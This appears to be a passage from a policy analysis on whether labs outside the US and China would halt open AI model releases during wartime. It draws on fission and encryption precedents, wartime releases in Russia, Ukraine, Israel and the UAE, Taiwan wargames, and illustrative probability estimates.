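Foreign companies also gained. The German firm Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, and won half of Europe's internet banking market. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) gives this example and identifies 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong encryption, and according to the report, foreign products were on average about as good as American ones.

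A group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of that survey. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had found that American software still dominated the world market and that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised. But even a fifth of the 805 products would have given a foreign buyer plenty of choice.

Hiring the developers did not stop the free software either. When Young and Hudson joined the American company RSA Security in 1998, volunteers based mainly in Britain and Germany continued their work under the name OpenSSL.

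### The Wassenaar decision of 1998

The US government also pressed its allies to adopt similar controls. Its special envoy for encryption, David Aaron, travelled the world to promote key recovery, according to *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by EPIC, an American privacy group that opposed the controls. The main negotiation took place in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use items.

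In December 1998 the Wassenaar members agreed to require licences for mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. Taylor (1998) reported in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries* that the limit would last two years, after which the members would review it. The United States failed to win special treatment for products with key recovery. Germany's economics ministry announced that companies could still export encryption without depositing keys with the government.

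Free-software developers first feared that the agreement would cover their software too. The published text kept an exception for software in the public domain, and the GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* concluded that the scare had probably been a false alarm. EU export law still has a similar exemption.

But each government applied the agreement in its own way. Finnish officials said that nothing would change for public-domain software. A Danish ministry reportedly told a website's administrator to stop offering PGP. The GNU Project reported that Australia had changed its definition of the public domain so that it could ban the export of free encryption software.

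This is mixed evidence for premise 2 of the argument for closure, that allied governments would agree to secrecy. Under American pressure, 33 governments accepted a common limit on commercial products in peacetime. The limit exempted free publication, but one close American ally restricted such publication anyway.

### Why Washington relaxed its rules

In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single technical review. Programmers could post open-source encryption online if they notified the government. That October it eased exports to the EU and eight other countries. Officials explained the change alongside the EU's new rules in *Encryption Policy* (2000), a set of questions and answers.

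Foreign publication was one of several causes. American companies complained that the rules cost them sales and helped foreign competitors. The Cato Institute's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* argued that foreign products were at least as good. Hoffman presented the survey's findings to Congress in June 1999, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* describes the work as "arguably leading to changes" in the controls. Online shopping and banking had also made strong encryption necessary, and the court cases were still going on.

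American AI companies could make the same complaint in a war if Washington stopped them from releasing open models while Mistral and others kept releasing theirs. But the encryption controls lasted for most of a decade after foreign programmers began to publish equivalents. A blockade of Taiwan could end before such a complaint had any effect.

### How closely AI resembles either case

AI papers and model weights differ enough that each needs its own column in the comparison.

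| | Fission papers, 1939 | Encryption software, 1990s | AI papers | Weights of a leading open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of repeating the work | About $2,000 and an afternoon for Szilard's neutron experiment | A few programmers' time | From a few chips to a full training run | Thousands of chips for months |
| Groups able to do it | Two measuring the key neutrons | Hundreds of companies, plus volunteers | Many companies and universities | A small number of companies and state-backed labs |
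| Publisher's country at war | France from September, not before | No | Only in a wider war | Only in a wider war |
| Scarce hardware needed for use | Yes, to build a reactor or bomb | No | Often, for training | Yes, but only a few high-end chips |

Although few groups worked on fission, secrecy was difficult because the experiments were so easy to repeat. Kowarski recalled in a 1964 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Lew Kowarski's Interview*) that several American laboratories repeated one early fission experiment the day they heard about it. The first Paris result on neutrons came only about eight days before Fermi's.

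Koch could write a substitute for PGP, but a large AI model is much harder to replace. No volunteer could train an equivalent of Mistral Large 4, for example. A few companies could therefore keep new open weights scarce by not publishing, provided that the Chinese labs did not publish either.

Fission research is a better guide to AI papers than encryption is. The French papers of 1939 gave other scientists an idea that was useful only to a country with the money and materials to develop it, and a paper on training models with fewer chips would give China the same kind of idea. But Breit could stop most American fission papers by writing to a few editors, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper online without an editor's approval. Joliot's group was also among the world leaders in its field, while European AI models trail the best closed ones, so an enemy would lose less if Europeans stopped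 publishing now than if Joliot's group had stopped in 1939.

Joliot's behaviour in the fission case suggests that French labs would stop publishing if France were fighting. In a war confined to Asia, France would be more like the United States in June 1940, neutral but sympathetic to one side. American physicists chose secrecy then because they feared a German bomb and thought their own country might have to fight. French AI researchers might feel much less threatened by China.

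Encryption software is more like model weights than fission research is, since both are finished tools that anyone can copy and run. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had fought the encryption controls in court, compared the June 2026 order against Anthropic to those controls and repeated its argument that code is speech. The comparison is weaker for a model with strong hacking skills, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it. The German government therefore had good reason to fund the encryption program GnuPG, but it would have to be more cautious about funding a model that criminals could use to attack German hospitals.

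The programmers of the 1990s were also harder to pressure than today's AI labs. Koch could write GnuPG on an ordinary computer and needed nothing from Washington, whereas Mistral depends on American chips.

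## What AI labs in countries at war have done since 2022

AI labs in countries at war are a closer comparison than physicists and programmers. Russia, Ukraine, Israel and the United Arab Emirates have all been at war at some point since 2022, and developers in all four published open weights after the fighting began.

For each war, the table shows the situation beforehand and a release from after it started. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at the UAE on 28 February 2026. Sizes are in parameters. The MIT licence is a standard licence about as permissive as Apache 2.0.

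| Developer | Before the war | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Sber (Russia) | ruDALL-E, November 2021: 1.3 billion, Apache 2.0 | GigaChat 3.5, July 2026: 432 billion, MIT |
| Yandex (Russia) | Large language models only in its own products | YaLM, June 2022: 100 billion, Apache 2.0 |
| Ukrainian developer community | No large language model | Lapa, October 2025: 12 billion, Google's Gemma terms |
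| AI21 (Israel) | Jurassic-2, March 2023: paid service only | Jamba, March 2024: 52 billion, Apache 2.0 |
| Dicta (Israel) | DictaLM, September 2023: 7 billion, Creative Commons | DictaLM 2.0, April 2024: 7 billion, Apache 2.0 |
| MBZUAI (UAE) | K2 Think V2, January 2026: 70 billion, Apache 2.0 | K2 Horizon, September 2026: up to 375 billion, with data and code |
| TII (UAE) | Falcon-H1R, January 2026: 7 billion, TII's own licence | Falcon Perception, spring 2026: 0.6 billion, open source |

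### Russia

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, published the weights of its large language model YaLM four months after the invasion of Ukraine. It had trained the model on 800 Nvidia chips for 65 days. Few larger models were free to download at the time. Yandex did not publish the weights of another large language model until February 2025, when it released one with 8 billion parameters under a licence that limits free commercial use.

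The war is probably not the main reason for that 32-month gap. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed that language models could make money, and several American companies became more secretive at about the same time. Yandex's Dutch parent company was also selling its Russian business.

Sber, a state-controlled bank and Russia's other main AI developer, later published much larger models. In November 2025 it released GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters. Sber's page for the model, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* (salute-developers), emphasises that the company trained it "without relying on foreign base weights". Sber published speech, image and video models at the same time (Hipolito, 2025, *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media*), and released all of them under the MIT licence (Business Report, 2025).

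Sber followed with GigaChat 3.5 in July 2026. Its Hugging Face page, ai-sage's *GigaChat 3.5*, offers the finished model, the base model and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Few companies publish checkpoints, because outsiders can use them to study how a model was trained.

Sber probably wanted to show that Russia could build its own AI despite sanctions, a motive that a French lab would not share. The United States has had the bank under its strictest financial sanctions since April 2022, but Hugging Face, an American company, was still hosting its models more than four years later. So American sanctions on a lab do not automatically remove its weights from American websites. They might if the US government cared more about the model, but it had little reason to care about GigaChat 3.5, whose five versions together drew only about 2,000 downloads a month.

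Russian researchers also kept publishing papers. In July 2024, a team from Yandex, two Moscow universities and an Austrian institute presented AQLM at a leading machine-learning conference in Vienna. AQLM compresses a language model to about two bits per parameter, so it can run on far fewer chips. The team also released the code, which anyone could use, including an army short of chips. A year later, Sber's engineers published a paper on GigaChat at another major conference.

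### Ukraine

Ukraine's government has argued for openness more forcefully than most governments at peace. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then acting minister of digital transformation, wrote in his foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), "Openness isn't optional. It's survival." He argued that a government using AI in defence or health care needs to be able to inspect it. Ukraine has also published the code of Diia, a government services app used by more than 23 million people.

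The war gives Ukraine a practical reason to want open weights. Roman Kyslyi, who directs AI policy at the digital ministry, told Reuters in July 2026 that the government would favour models it could run on its own servers, because a supplier can restrict or switch off a model it hosts. ZN.ua, which carried the interview, reports that he thought the American order against Anthropic had made this need more obvious. He did not mind which country a model came from, provided Ukraine controlled the copy it used.

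Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, are building a national language model called Siaivo ("radiance") on Gemma, Google's open-weight model. In *Suggest a name for the Ukrainian language model*, the ministry promised to make it open source for businesses after testing. The ministry also plans to publish the Ukrainian datasets made for the project, according to Internetua.

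But Siaivo is late. In August 2026 the ministry expected to finish a test version by the end of December and open it to the public in January 2027, the business newspaper Економічна правда reported in *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*. The ministry had earlier promised a first version by December 2025, and then a public test in late spring 2026. The developers told Економічна правда that they first had to train a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to practise every step before paying for a larger one. In November they were still looking for volunteers to check scanned documents for the training data. Siaivo is therefore evidence of what a government at war intends to publish, and Lapa is the better example of a finished Ukrainian release. In August the ministry did publish the code and datasets it uses to rank how well models handle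 Ukrainian, Internetua reports.

Ukraine's defence ministry runs Avengers AI Labs, a platform with about 5 million labelled images and video frames from the front. Developers use them to train models that recognise tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. The ministry says these systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

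Only approved companies can use the platform. In September 2026 Britain became the first foreign country to get access, but British companies have to work inside a secure system and cannot download the data. Ukraine also removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026). Ukrainian companies have a similar secure environment, the Dataroom, built with the American company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, 2026). More than 100 Ukrainian companies were training models on combat data by June, according to УНН's *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ* (2026).

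This division makes military sense. Russia can already download Gemma, and a version with better Ukrainian would give it little extra. But labelled combat footage would help Russia work out what Ukrainian drones can recognise and how to hide from them.

Siaivo may still test the boundary between civilian and military models, because Ukraine wants it for both uses, according to StratNews Global's *Ukraine Develops National AI Model on Google’s Gemma Framework*. The ministry could publish a general version and keep a version trained for military use to itself, as the French armed forces could with a Mistral model. A general model that was very good at hacking would be much harder to classify as civilian or military, and no Ukrainian lab has had such a model to publish.

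### Israel

AI21, a Tel Aviv company, became more open during the war. Before the war, it offered its main Jurassic models only as a paid service. In March 2024, less than six months after the Hamas attack, it published the weights of its Jamba model and a paper explaining the model's unusual design. That August it released a version with 398 billion parameters, free for everyone except large companies. Competition from Meta and Mistral, which were giving models away, explains the change better than the war does.

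The research directorate of Israel's defence ministry supported some of this openness by sponsoring a public leaderboard for Hebrew language models, which opened in May 2024 and encouraged developers to publish. The army was far less open about its own systems. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, the system the army used to flag suspected militants in Gaza, comes from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists.

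Israeli universities also kept publishing. In October 2024, researchers at the Technion and their co-authors released a paper, with code, on how language models internally represent whether an answer is true. The main disruption to universities was reserve duty, which took away so many students and staff that the 2023–24 academic year did not begin until the end of December.

### The United Arab Emirates

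Of the four, the UAE most resembles the countries in the argument for closure, because it is an American partner that depends on American chips. It also fought beside the United States. American officials credit it with joining strikes, intercepting Iranian missiles and drones, and helping protect ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict*.

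TII released Falcon Perception around the time of the heaviest fighting, though the exact date is uncertain. *UAE's TII Unveils Falcon Perception* (AcademicJobs) dates the release to 31 March 2026. The institute last updated its Hugging Face collection for the model on 6 April, two days before the ceasefire. But TII's own announcement (2026) is dated 3 May and describes the open release as still to come.

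Falcon Perception finds and outlines objects that a user describes in words, such as "the red car". This is closer to what a drone needs than anything a chatbot does, so TII's willingness to publish the model is more significant than the model's small size suggests. But its release gave Iran little, because by TII's account it roughly matches SAM 3, which Meta had already put online for anyone to download.

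The largest release came on 3 September, five months after the ceasefire, when MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models published six K2 Horizon models, the biggest more than five times the size of K2 Think V2. The institute also released the training data, code and checkpoints so that others could reproduce the work. Eric Xing, its founder, wanted to set "a reference point for what a truly open model release can look like" (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). In October TII published Falcon-Emirati, a model for the local dialect (Alsuwaidi, *Falcon-Emirati*, 2026).

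K2 Horizon appeared less than two months after the United States eased its chip rules for the UAE. If the United States privately attached a condition against open models, that condition did not cover K2 Horizon. But the United States had no obvious reason to object to the release, because the UAE was by then observing a ceasefire and its enemy could already download better Chinese models.

### Countries that stayed out

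No French, British or Canadian lab appears to have announced a stricter release policy because of any of these wars. In France, for example, an international team began training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on a public supercomputer on 11 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The team published the weights in July, when France was already sending artillery to Ukraine. Stability AI released its first Stable Diffusion model from London in August 2022. Mistral was founded more than a year into the war.

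Cohere kept its models closed until early 2024, when it began to publish weights. All of these decisions are easier to explain by competition for users and researchers than by events in Ukraine or Gaza.

If the war in Ukraine changed the publishing policy of any lab in a country not fighting in it, it led that lab to publish more. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, has released several free models adapted to Ukrainian, and people downloaded the first more than 10,000 times within a few months.

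### Cutting off people instead of publications

Western governments and institutions did restrict Russia's access to research, but they mostly did it by excluding people and organisations:

- In February 2022 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, a Moscow university that it had helped to found.
- In March 2022 Britain stopped funding new research projects with Russia.
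- In April 2022 GitHub suspended accounts linked to Sber and another sanctioned bank. Sber was nevertheless able to post GigaChat 3 there in 2025.
- In October 2024 the developers of Linux, the free operating system, removed about a dozen Russians from their list of maintainers because of sanctions, mainly those on employers.

The Russian maintainers lost their official role but could still download all the Linux source code. A Russian engineer could not join a British-funded project but could read its papers and run Stable Diffusion. Most of these measures applied to people because of their employer or institution. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreigner.

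Israeli researchers faced some exclusion too. Ghent University in Belgium cut its ties with Israeli universities in 2024, and in July 2025 the European Commission proposed barring Israeli start-ups from one of the EU's innovation funds. Neither measure stopped Israeli labs from publishing, or European labs from publishing work that Israelis could read.

Exclusion does little harm to the country that imposes it, because its own researchers lose a few partners but keep their audience. In a war over Taiwan, European governments would probably start the same way, by ending joint projects with Chinese universities and removing Chinese companies from cloud services. The US government might consider this inadequate, because people in China could still download public files.

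### How far the evidence goes

The four cases do show that being at war does not by itself make a country's labs stop publishing general-purpose models. The governments of Ukraine and the UAE paid for or promised open models while their countries were under missile attack. Joliot's group stopped publishing on fission once France was at war, but fission was a possible weapon, so that research is more like Ukraine's combat footage, which Ukraine keeps secret, than like a general-purpose model.

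The cases are much weaker evidence of whether a lab would resist a request for secrecy. Washington was still allowing American companies to publish open weights, and it is not known to have asked Ukraine, Israel or the UAE to withhold any. Premise 1 therefore did not hold in any of these cases, and someone who accepted the whole argument for closure would have predicted the same releases.

None of the labs was at the frontier either. Their countries' enemies could download Chinese or American models that were at least as good, so withholding their own work would have achieved almost nothing. The same is true of Mistral today. But if Chinese labs stopped publishing, these wars would be a poor guide to what France would do.

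Russia started its war and was not a junior partner in an alliance, so its record is better evidence of how China or the United States might behave than of how France might. It shows that a major power can fight a long war without closing its AI labs, but Russia was trying to catch up in AI and had few secrets worth protecting.

There is also a problem of visibility. Outsiders can count the models that labs released but not those they held back.

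### What would count as a precedent

A convincing precedent for closure would be a lab outside the United States and China that had regularly published models near the frontier, and then stopped because an ally at war asked it to. Three kinds of evidence would help to establish the cause:

- a letter, contract or chip licence that made silence a condition;
- an official or employee who confirmed the request;
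- a finished model that the lab had promised to publish and then withheld, while similar labs elsewhere kept to their schedules.

The lab's country should not be under attack, since it might be protecting its own secrets. The pause in publishing should also last longer than Mistral's staged release of Large 4. A comparable lab that was asked not to publish but did so anyway would be an equally strong precedent for continued publication.

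## Three possible wars worked through

No third-country lab has publicly reported a wartime request to stop publishing. Wargames, in which experts play the governments involved in a crisis, offer some indirect evidence of how these labs' governments would respond to such a request. The games about Taiwan deal with ships, sanctions and weapons rather than AI models, but they show how much experts expect each government to risk to help the United States. A government that would not tax Chinese ships for that purpose might also refuse to stop its leading AI company from publishing, although delaying one model would do far less damage than a trade war with China.

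### Forecasts of a war over Taiwan

American officials thought a Chinese invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason was a purge that had left only President Xi and one other active member on China's seven-seat military commission. Another was that Beijing wanted to see who won Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expected the risk to rise if the ruling party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, won again. The Estonian institute ICDS (2026) did not expect an attack before or during 2028.

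Forecasters consider a blockade much more likely than an invasion. In about November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a full-scale invasion of Taiwan a 10% chance by 2028 (casens 2022, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*). On a separate question, 90 users gave a full-scale blockade a 40% chance by 2030 and 70% by 2035. Those figures are a year old, and they do not cover whether the United States would fight to break the blockade.

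Earlier predictions of a war over Taiwan have a poor record. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several, including an American admiral's warning that China might invade in 2022 or 2023. None of them covers how long a war would last or whether Europe would join. According to The Straits Times, one official believed the wars in Ukraine and Iran had taught China to move fast and avoid a long fight, but Russia also expected a short war in 2022.

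### A short blockade

CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes 26 games about a blockade, played in weekly turns for up to 20 weeks. In one, American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys through Chinese attacks and eventually restored Taiwan's electricity, but lost more than a hundred merchant ships. The designers found pressure to escalate at every level of violence, so a blockade that began as a short crisis could easily become a long war.

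Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst who had played a version of the game, thought Washington would struggle to build a coalition against a blockade because the blockade would not clearly threaten many other countries. That weakens premise 2, since a French minister who saw no threat to France would have little reason to restrain a French lab.

Washington might not ask European governments to restrict AI publishing. *East Asia and Europe Dual Contingency Simulation* (Málek and Abram, 2026) describes an exercise in Paris in which China imposed a quarantine on Taiwan, stopping selected ships without declaring a blockade, while Russia threatened NATO's eastern members. The American players negotiated with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan well before they coordinated with Europe. The European players never imposed sanctions on whole Chinese industries, even after losing access to Taiwanese chips and suffering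 Chinese cyberattacks.

A second exercise, in Brussels, moved from a quarantine in October 2028 to a blockade and then to open war in March 2029. *Europe's Taiwan Dilemma* (Szatkowski, Manea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the French players wanted to try EU measures before matching American tariffs, while the British joined an American counter-blockade of Chinese shipping. Saboteurs and hackers also struck Europe during the blockade, shutting the port of Rotterdam. An attack like that might persuade a French minister that releasing another model with strong hacking skills would be reckless, or that European defenders needed one.

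The Brussels exercise had no Canadian or Emirati team. Canadian officials have said little about what their government would do. In parliamentary proceedings published on openparliament.ca, one preferred "not to speculate" on its posture in a Taiwan conflict. In other testimony on the site, an official said the forces then in place would not suit such a conflict. Delaying a model's release would be an easy way for Canada to show support without sending ships.

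The threat to cut off chips would be weak during a blockade. Málek and Abram estimate that Taiwan's chip factories would begin shutting down within seven to ten days of losing gas imports, and EUISS's *Preventing war in East Asia* (2024) also expects Taiwanese chip production to stop. The UAE would still want to protect its future supply, so it would probably postpone publishing a strong model if an American official asked.

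The table gives the most likely outcome for each country. "Near the frontier" means within about six months of the best closed models. Mistral Large 4 counts as "well behind" because its general ability score is less than half the best closed model's.

| Short blockade | Papers | Weights well behind the frontier | Weights near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Continue | Continue | Continue, with a delay if the model is very good at hacking |
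| UK | Continue | Continue | Delayed if Washington asks |
| Canada | Continue | Continue | Delayed if Washington asks |
| UAE | Continue | Continue | Delayed if Washington asks |
| Japan | Continue | Continue | Delayed, probably without a request |
| South Korea | Continue | Continue | Uncertain |

Japan differs from the rest because it would be so close to the fighting. In the Brussels exercise, Japan opened its whole territory to American forces during the blockade. The evidence on South Korea conflicts. It joined the American coalition in the Paris exercise, but players in a separate game in Seoul expected China to offer the country economic benefits to stay out, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

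### A long war in Asia

In the Brussels exercise, the American players wanted munitions, drones, secure communications equipment and dual-use components from Europe because American forces were running short. They did not ask for combat forces, and Europe sent none to the Pacific. European factories shipped the supplies across the Atlantic, and the EU began to coordinate production as a wartime government would. It still tried to keep talking to Beijing, and its members agreed only on narrow sanctions against critical Chinese industries.

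This would make it harder for France to stay out of decisions about AI publication. A government supplying parts for American missiles could not easily explain why a Paris company was giving China a model that helped defeat them. In *Europe Might Sit Out In An Indo-Pacific War*, van Hooft (2026) revisits his earlier argument that such a war would probably draw Europe in and weaken it, even if it tried to stay out.

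But the same supplies would give Europe some protection from American pressure. If the United States needed French components every week, it would be more reluctant to cut off a French company's supply of chips. Szatkowski and colleagues caution that the shipments worked only because their scenario assumed Europe had greatly expanded its arms production by 2029. Without that expansion, Europe would have less to bargain with.

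The American players in Paris threatened their European allies with sanctions and restricted access to the American market unless they joined American sanctions on Russia. The demand was about trade, but Washington could make a similar one about model weights.

US allies declined to provide military help in the 2026 war with Iran after Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Washington Times. The United States had not told them before it attacked Iran. European leaders would find it harder to justify refusing if China struck first over Taiwan.

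France would probably let Mistral publish any model clearly weaker than what China already had, but come under increasing pressure over anything stronger. Most of the European players in Brussels hoped to mediate between Washington and Beijing, which gives France another reason not to adopt American secrecy as a general policy.

Britain would agree sooner, and would probably also ask for restrictions on a few sensitive papers. Canada would likely follow on models near the frontier. Its cabinet can use emergency powers when an ally is at war, and its companies depend heavily on the American market. But Canada would have little reason to stop Cohere from publishing older models.

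The UAE has tried to avoid choosing sides. Wilson Center's *America’s Key Gulf Arab Partners Embrace Non-Alignment, With a Tilt Toward China* reports that it declared itself non-aligned over Taiwan. Even when Iran was bombarding the Gulf states in March 2026, they at first only defended themselves, according to Chatham House's *Should the Gulf Arab states join the war against Iran?* (2026). American officials later said the UAE had joined strikes. The UAE would have much less reason to fight over Taiwan.

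Abu Dhabi's labs would still be subject to American terms if the UAE stayed out of the fighting. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that few people in the Gulf expect China to protect them. Several Gulf states have looked for other security partners since the Iran war, and the UAE has strengthened its defence ties with India, according to MEI's *The Gulf's China Conundrum*. But India cannot supply a substitute for American AI chips. The UAE could therefore remain neutral and still agree not to publish its best models.

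| Long war in Asia | Papers | Weights well behind the frontier | Weights near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Continue | Continue | Probably continue while Chinese labs publish, probably stop if they don't |
| UK | Continue, with a few held back | Continue | Stop |
| Canada | Continue | Continue | Probably stop |
| UAE | Continue | Probably continue | Stop |
| Japan | Military topics stop | Continue after review | Stop |
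| South Korea | Military topics stop if it joins the war | Continue | Stop if it joins the war |

### A general war

If an enemy attacked French, British or Canadian territory, each government would restrict dangerous models whether or not Washington asked, and few labs would want to resist.

The exercises are less useful here. The designers of the Brussels game assumed that Russia would pressure NATO but not launch a full-scale attack, to keep the players focused on Taiwan. The sabotage in the game was still serious enough for Germany to declare a national emergency and for several governments to discuss invoking their mutual-defence clauses. France and Britain also explored coordinated nuclear signals to deter Russia.

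In the Paris exercise, Poland quickly prepared for a possible war with Russia, while France's steps were partly symbolic. French AI labs might therefore keep publishing until France was at war, as French fission researchers did in 1939.

Even in this war, governments would be unlikely to stop all publication of AI research. Ukraine's government has promoted open models under bombardment while keeping its combat footage secret, and European governments could do the same. They would also have an immediate use for models that hospitals, railways and army units could run offline, and publishing an older model is a simple way to get it to all of them.

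| General war | Papers | Weights well behind the frontier | Weights near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Military topics stop | Continue after review | Stop |
| UK | Military topics stop | Continue after review | Stop |
| Canada | Military topics stop | Continue after review | Stop |
| UAE | Continue unless it is fighting | Probably continue | Stop |
| Japan | Military topics stop | Continue after review | Stop |
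| South Korea | Military topics stop | Continue after review | Stop |

"Military topics" would be hard to define. A paper on guiding drones would clearly qualify, but one on training models with fewer chips could help either an army or a chatbot company. Officials would probably start with the few labs they already knew and miss much of what academics posted.

### A French lab in numbers

The least certain entry in these tables is for a French lab with a model near the frontier during a long war in Asia. Multiplying the likelihoods of the steps shows where the uncertainty comes from. The numbers here are illustrative, not measurements or forecasts.

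Suppose there is a 60% chance that Washington asks France to stop the release. If it asks, there is a 40% chance that France agrees and orders the lab not to publish. If France gives the order, there is a 95% chance that the lab complies. The likelihood of closure by this route is:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.228, or about 23%

Washington could also go directly to the lab after a French refusal. The chance that it asks and France refuses is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Suppose there is then a 50% chance that it threatens the lab's chips or its American business, and a 50% chance that the lab gives in:

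0.36 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.09, or 9%

The two routes cannot both happen, because one requires France to agree and the other requires it to refuse. Their likelihoods can therefore be added, which gives a total of about 32%. That total leaves out labs that stop publishing for purely commercial reasons.

| Change to one number | Through a French order | Through direct US pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
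| No change | 23% | 9% | 32% |
| Chance of a US request falls to 30% | 11% | 5% | 16% |
| Chance of French agreement falls to 20% | 11% | 12% | 23% |
| Chance of French agreement rises to 80% | 46% | 3% | 49% |
| The lab always gives in to direct pressure | 23% | 18% | 41% |

Halving the chance of a request halves the total, because both routes begin with a request. The total falls by only nine points if the chance of French agreement is halved instead, since Washington can still pressure the lab if France refuses.

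The calculation has a flaw, though, because the steps are not independent. Whether Chinese labs are still publishing would affect both Washington's decision and France's. Suppose there is an even chance that they have stopped, and consider each possibility separately:

- If Chinese labs still publish, Washington has little to gain. Put the chance of a request at 30% and of French agreement at 20%. The total is about 12%.
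- If Chinese labs have stopped, the French model may be the best one that anyone can download. Put the chance of a request at 90% and of French agreement at 60%. The total is about 60%.

The average of the two is 36%, up from the original 32%, even though the chances of a request and of agreement still average 60% and 40%. It is higher because Washington would make three-quarters of its requests when Chinese labs had stopped publishing, which is also when France would be most likely to agree. The chance of agreement after a request is therefore 50% rather than 40%.

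The range from 12% to 60% is more useful than the average. Anyone predicting what a French lab would do should first find out what Chinese labs are doing.

Other links could raise or lower the result. Heavy American losses might make Washington more demanding and France more sympathetic. If the French government refused, it might provoke more American pressure, but it might also protect the lab with money or a legal order, which would make the lab less likely to give in.

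### A lab that reaches the frontier as war begins

Suppose fighting starts over Taiwan in the same week that a Paris lab previews a model equal to the best American one and promises to publish the weights three weeks later. Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so the lab could no longer argue that China already had something as good. Publishing the French model could save Chinese developers much of the time they would need to catch up.

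Washington would almost certainly ask France to stop the release. The French armed forces would also want to keep such a model from their own enemies. And France could share the model privately with the United States in return for chips or access to American models. AI Frontiers argues that a middle power has to be indispensable to its patron as well as trustworthy, and a government that had a frontier model and kept it secure would be both.

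If the chance of a request rises to 95% and the chance of French agreement rises to 80%, and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of closure is about 77%. A permissive government would therefore probably change its mind before the three weeks were up. The lab might not object much, because it could charge a great deal for access to a model that good.

The government could fail in two ways. The lab might post the weights without a preview, giving the government no chance to stop the release. Or the lab's real advance might be a training method that needs far fewer chips. The government could ask one known lab to withhold one paper, but other researchers might soon find the same method, just as physicists in Paris and New York both found in 1939 that fission releases neutrons.

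This case is possible but unlikely, because a French lab with far less computing power than its American rivals would need an unusually large efficiency gain to match them.

### A published model in a Chinese weapon

Suppose investigators find a French open-weight model in a Chinese drone that hit an American ship and killed sailors. Newspapers would run the story next to photographs of the dead, and the US government would demand that France act.

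The model would almost certainly be small, since the data-centre chips that Large 4 needs would not fit in a small drone. Investigators could identify an exact copy by comparing its weights with the public file. They would have more trouble if Chinese engineers had only trained another model on the French model's answers.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot for military use on Meta's Llama. The discovery embarrassed Meta but did not end its releases. A few days later the company opened its models to American defence agencies, and the following April it published the weights of Llama 4. This is only a partial precedent for a wartime decision, because it happened in peacetime and nobody had died.

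A French government would probably respond within weeks, if only because doing nothing would look callous. It could not remove the model from Chinese drones, so it would act on the next release. The easiest answer to give Washington would be a review before publication, or a delay of a few months for models that recognise targets or help with hacking. A permanent ban is less likely while China can use its own open models for the same purpose.

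Finding a French model in a Russian weapon might have more legal effect, because the EU's formal embargo on Russia would support an export letter against the lab's next model. Neither discovery would give officials much reason to restrict papers, unless the weapon relied on a method the lab had recently described.

If such discoveries became common, China might restrict its own models too. AI Frontiers suggests that serious harm from widely available models could force even China to cut back on open releases. French secrecy would then be more valuable to the US, and so more likely.

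### Signs that closure has begun

Some signs would appear before any government announced a policy. Labs already delay model releases and leave out methods in peacetime, so the useful evidence is a change from each lab's usual practice.

- **Longer gaps between preview and weights.** Mistral took 23 days with Large 4. A gap of three months or more, without a technical explanation, would be a warning, especially if the lab stopped giving a date.
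- **Missing methods sections.** This would mean most if the developers of Apertus or K2 Horizon began to leave out their data and code.
- **New national control lists.** An EU member that controlled model weights under Article 9 would have to publish the measure. The wording to look for is a statement that the public-domain exemption does not apply.
- **American rules on weights.** BIS could put weights back on its control list without the old exclusion for published models. Lawyers would notice within hours.
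- **Chip licences with publication terms.** These terms might first appear in a contract, a leak or a company's report to investors. The renewal of G42's approval, due by April 2027, will be an early chance to see whether Washington asks for any.

A lab might also stop releasing its weights to make more money, which from outside can look the same as a secrecy order. One way to tell them apart is to see what the lab still sells. A lab that wants more revenue will keep selling private copies to foreign banks and manufacturers, while one under a secrecy order will turn some of those customers away or ask its government to approve them first.

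Timing would also help show why a lab had delayed a release. Mistral, Cohere and MBZUAI have different owners, customers and release schedules, so if all three postponed releasing their weights in the same fortnight, soon after a visit from American officials, commercial reasons would be a poor explanation.
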